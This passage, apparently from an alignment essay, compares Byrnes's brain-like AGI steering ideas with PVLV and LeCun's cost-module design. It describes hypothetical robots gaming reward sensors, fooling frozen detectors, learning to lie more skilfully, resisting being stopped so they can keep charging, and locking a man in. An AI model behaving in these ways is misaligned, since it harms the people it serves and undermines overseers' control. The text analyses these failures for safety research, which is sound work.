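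*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) shows how little of such a drive a programmer might have to write. Its reward is

r = e − ê

where e is the error in the system's prediction of what happens next, and ê is a learned estimate of how much error will remain once the system has learned from the event. Static on a television is unpredictable and stays that way, so e and ê might both be 0.9 and the reward is 0. A newly delivered cupboard might also give an error of 0.9, but if the robot can soon learn what is inside, ê might be 0.2 and the reward 0.7. The programmer writes the subtraction, and training supplies ê. Even a category A drive can therefore depend on a learned evaluator.

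Byrnes expects programmers to combine category A with category C by default, because category C drives are easy to write and work well at first. A reward for a higher bank balance would produce a useful system until the system became capable enough to borrow the money or hack into the bank's website. The dish sensor has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since the robot could get more reward by taking dishes out of the rack and putting them back.

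Byrnes bases the line between A and B partly on high-functioning sociopaths, who can understand science and carry out elaborate plans although their social instincts are very different from most people's. Their abilities are good evidence that intelligence does not require the usual social instincts, but weaker evidence that it requires none, because Byrnes accepts that sociopaths have some and because they also grew up learning from other people.

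### Concepts that the program cannot find

The builders want the robot to care about the man's welfare, but no sensor measures that. The robot may well form a concept of his welfare as it learns, but the steering program cannot refer to that concept, for the same reason that it cannot refer to a concept of curing Alzheimer's disease. Byrnes considers this the main difficulty in designing a steering program.

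PVLV has the same difficulty, though it doesn't show in the simulations, because the experimenter knows what food is and switches on the food unit. There is no experimenter in the man's kitchen, so a detector has to switch on the unit.

Simple detectors can sometimes help a system learn a more complicated concept. Asterisk's essay describes a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman of how infants might learn what hands are. An innate detector notices when one object sets another moving, and the system learns to recognise the movers, which are mostly hands. If the system also has an innate face detector, it can learn which way people are looking, because people tend to look at what their hands are doing. This works because hands reliably move things, but it is much harder to think of a simple cue that reliably accompanies a person's welfare.

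Byrnes has sketched a more direct method, which he calls lousy. People would watch many videos and mark the moments when someone in them was flourishing. The marks would train an assessor, and the program would reward the system for thoughts that activated the assessor. A reader objected that nobody could tell if the assessor generalised wrongly, and Byrnes agreed.

Another reader suggested that people could play the steering role themselves. They would not have to understand the system's thoughts, just as the brainstem doesn't have to understand a chess player's thoughts. They could train assessors to predict things they do understand, such as the Earth's future climate, and then judge the predictions. The reader admitted that a complete list of such things might be impossible to write.

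Byrnes accepted the point about understanding and revised his text. He replied that people could grade a scorecard with entries such as honesty and rule-following, but that a program could do it just as well because we already know that honesty is good. A program could also keep up with ten thoughts a second, or 36,000 an hour, and Byrnes expects brain-like AGIs to run 10 to 100 times faster than a human brain.

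This reply is convincing for entries that everyone would grade the same way, but less so when entries conflict. For example, if the robot has lost a photograph of the man's wife, telling him will be honest but will also upset him. A person might judge that case better than a formula written years earlier. The score for honesty could still be wrong, whoever does the grading.

People could instead grade what the robot does, for example by pressing a reward button. Byrnes objects that they could then punish only the lies they noticed, which might teach the robot to lie more skilfully.

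### LeCun's intrinsic cost and critic

Yann LeCun proposed a similar division in 2022 in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a "cost module" that measures the system's discomfort as a single number. One part, the intrinsic cost, is fixed and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to a robot. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future values of the intrinsic cost. A learned world model predicts the results of different actions, and the system searches for actions that keep the cost low.

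The critic learns from stored records of past situations and the intrinsic costs that followed, as *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) explains. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) says that changes in the critic correspond to the influence of culture, norms and other people.

LeCun's intrinsic cost is close to Byrnes's steering program, and his critic is close to a thought assessor. But LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, where PVLV and Byrnes put learned evaluators. His critic predicts one number, whereas Byrnes has many assessors that each predict something different.

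LeCun wanted the intrinsic cost to be unchangeable so that the system could not drift towards bad behaviour. In his paper, he suggests that it might include battery level, pain, curiosity, praise from people, and discomfort when people are in pain. Byrnes objects in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the paper describes these in only a few phrases and never specifies the code. He also argues that some of them work against human control. For example, a robot with a drive to keep its battery charged has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it from charging.

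By 2026 LeCun had left Meta and was pursuing the idea at a new company, AMI Labs, which had $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In *World Models*, a lecture that April, LeCun (2026) still presented the 2022 paper as the long-term vision. He advised researchers to abandon reinforcement learning, except to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan does not turn out as predicted.

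The world model has developed much further than the cost module. In the robot planning that LeCun showed, the cost is the distance between the state the model predicts and a target state that the experimenter chooses. His diagrams add "guardrail" objectives to keep plans safe, and AMI Labs promises systems that plan "subject to safety guardrails", but LeCun does not specify in the slides what a guardrail would compute. The builders of the household robot need that part most. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction from AI.

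### Where wrong values could enter

*A detector that the robot can fool.* The robot's smile detector is a trained classifier that the builders have frozen. It may register a smile if a photograph of the man smiling falls in front of the camera. A PVLV robot would not plan this, but if it accidentally knocked the photograph into view, the burst of 0.9 would reinforce whatever it had just done. After enough repetitions, the robot would expect the reward and the burst would fade, but the habit would already have formed.

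A robot that plans could look for such tricks. Byrnes imagines a version of LeCun's design in which people score video frames for joy, praise, pain and so on, and programmers train a network on those scores and then freeze it. The system might then make films with strange textures that get abnormally high scores. Even if the network detected joy and praise accurately, it could reward the wrong thing, since people given a constant supply of heroin might smile and thank the robot for it.

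Freezing the detector may not keep its meaning fixed. One reader of Byrnes's critique pointed out that LeCun's intrinsic cost would probably receive the world model's learned representation instead of raw images. Byrnes replied that this representation would presumably keep changing as the system learned. A number in the detector's input that once represented a smile could then later represent something else, even though the detector's formula stayed the same.

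A learned evaluator may be accurate for the situations it has learned from but wrong about new ones. Planning makes this worse, because a system that compares thousands of plans will tend to pick those the evaluator overrates.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured a closely related effect in *CriticJEPA*. They used a frozen world model to steer a simulated ant-like robot through a maze. The planner repeatedly adjusted its actions to bring the predicted end point closer to a goal, and the researchers then carried out the actions from the same starting state. Over 720 starting states, the average real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 adjustments but was 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling throughout, and the gap between prediction and reality nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

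The researchers also asked the model to pick the best of eight plans from long searches. It was right 12.0 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. When the eight plans came from a generator trained on real movements, it was right 22 per cent of the time. The long searches had apparently found plans whose predicted results were better than their real results would be, and the model could no longer tell them apart.

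The world model was at fault here and the goal was correct, so this is not direct evidence about critics or thought assessors. But the same search would exploit errors in any learned part that scores plans. Liu and colleagues get better results by generating plans similar to those in the training data and adjusting them only a little. This would suit a robot that fetches slippers, but it would be harder to apply to the inventive systems that worry Byrnes, because people would want those to find plans unlike anything in the data.

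PVLV is less exposed to this problem because it does not score imagined plans. It assigns value to a cue only when the cue appears, and real outcomes can then correct that value. Adding a planner that used PVLV's learned values would remove this protection.

*A cue that gains value from another cue.* Suppose the man usually smiles when he sits in his armchair, so the robot comes to value the sight of him there. One evening the robot locks the front door just before he sits down, and he does not smile. Under Byrnes's rule or the 2020 version of PVLV, locking the door still gains some value through second-order conditioning as soon as he sits. The 2007 version would prevent this, and LeCun's critic should too if it learns only from the intrinsic costs in its records.

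Because the smile doesn't come, the robot will eventually value both the armchair and the locked door less. Until then, it has a reason to lock him in that its builders didn't write and that no detector has confirmed.

### Whether current AI lacks a rich built-in objective

Chen and Macosko suggest that AI is hard to align because it lacks anything like the brain's many innate drives. Developers make language models more capable by adding parameters and data, which resembles the growth of the Learning Subsystem. They deal with values afterwards, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions become the reward. Evolution, by contrast, gave animals many drives that check one another.

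This is mostly right as a description. But the network that predicts people's preferences can respond to many features of an answer, so these models may have a rich objective even though it isn't built in. In the terms used for the robot, developers have used a learned evaluator where Byrnes would use a hand-written program, and it can generalise badly, as any learned evaluator can.

Chen and Macosko's examples count against the stronger claim that a rich set of innate drives would solve the problem. Humans have such a set and still eat too much sugar. Caribou migrate according to day length even though climate change has shifted the growth of the plants they eat. A simple objective is enough when it captures the whole goal. The chess program AlphaZero had a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it learned to do exactly what its designers wanted.

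Adding drives could help or harm. If each of 20 drives had an independent 5 per cent chance of containing a serious loophole, the chance of at least one loophole would be about 64 per cent. But a second drive might penalise the behaviour that exploits a loophole in the first. Researchers could test this by training two copies of the robot in simulation, one with a single score for tidiness and one with 20 competing drives, then counting something that neither reward includes, such as objects hidden or damaged out of sight. If Chen and Macosko are right, the second robot should do better, and its advantage should last as both become more capable.

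Byrnes would not expect evidence from language models to settle the matter, because he thinks they are a different kind of system. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he says they are not AGI. For example, he says they fail "comically" at founding a company and building it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. He also argues that they mostly follow instructions sensibly because they learned by imitating people, and that a brain-like AGI trained by reward would not have this benefit.

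Language models have nonetheless achieved a lot. In his April 2026 lecture, LeCun credited AI with writing code, passing the bar exam and winning the International Mathematical Olympiad, although he too advised people interested in human-level AI not to work on language models. None of these achievements involves running a project for years without human help, so Byrnes's example is a harder test. Byrnes's argument about imitation also applies less to a language model the more of its ability comes from reinforcement learning.
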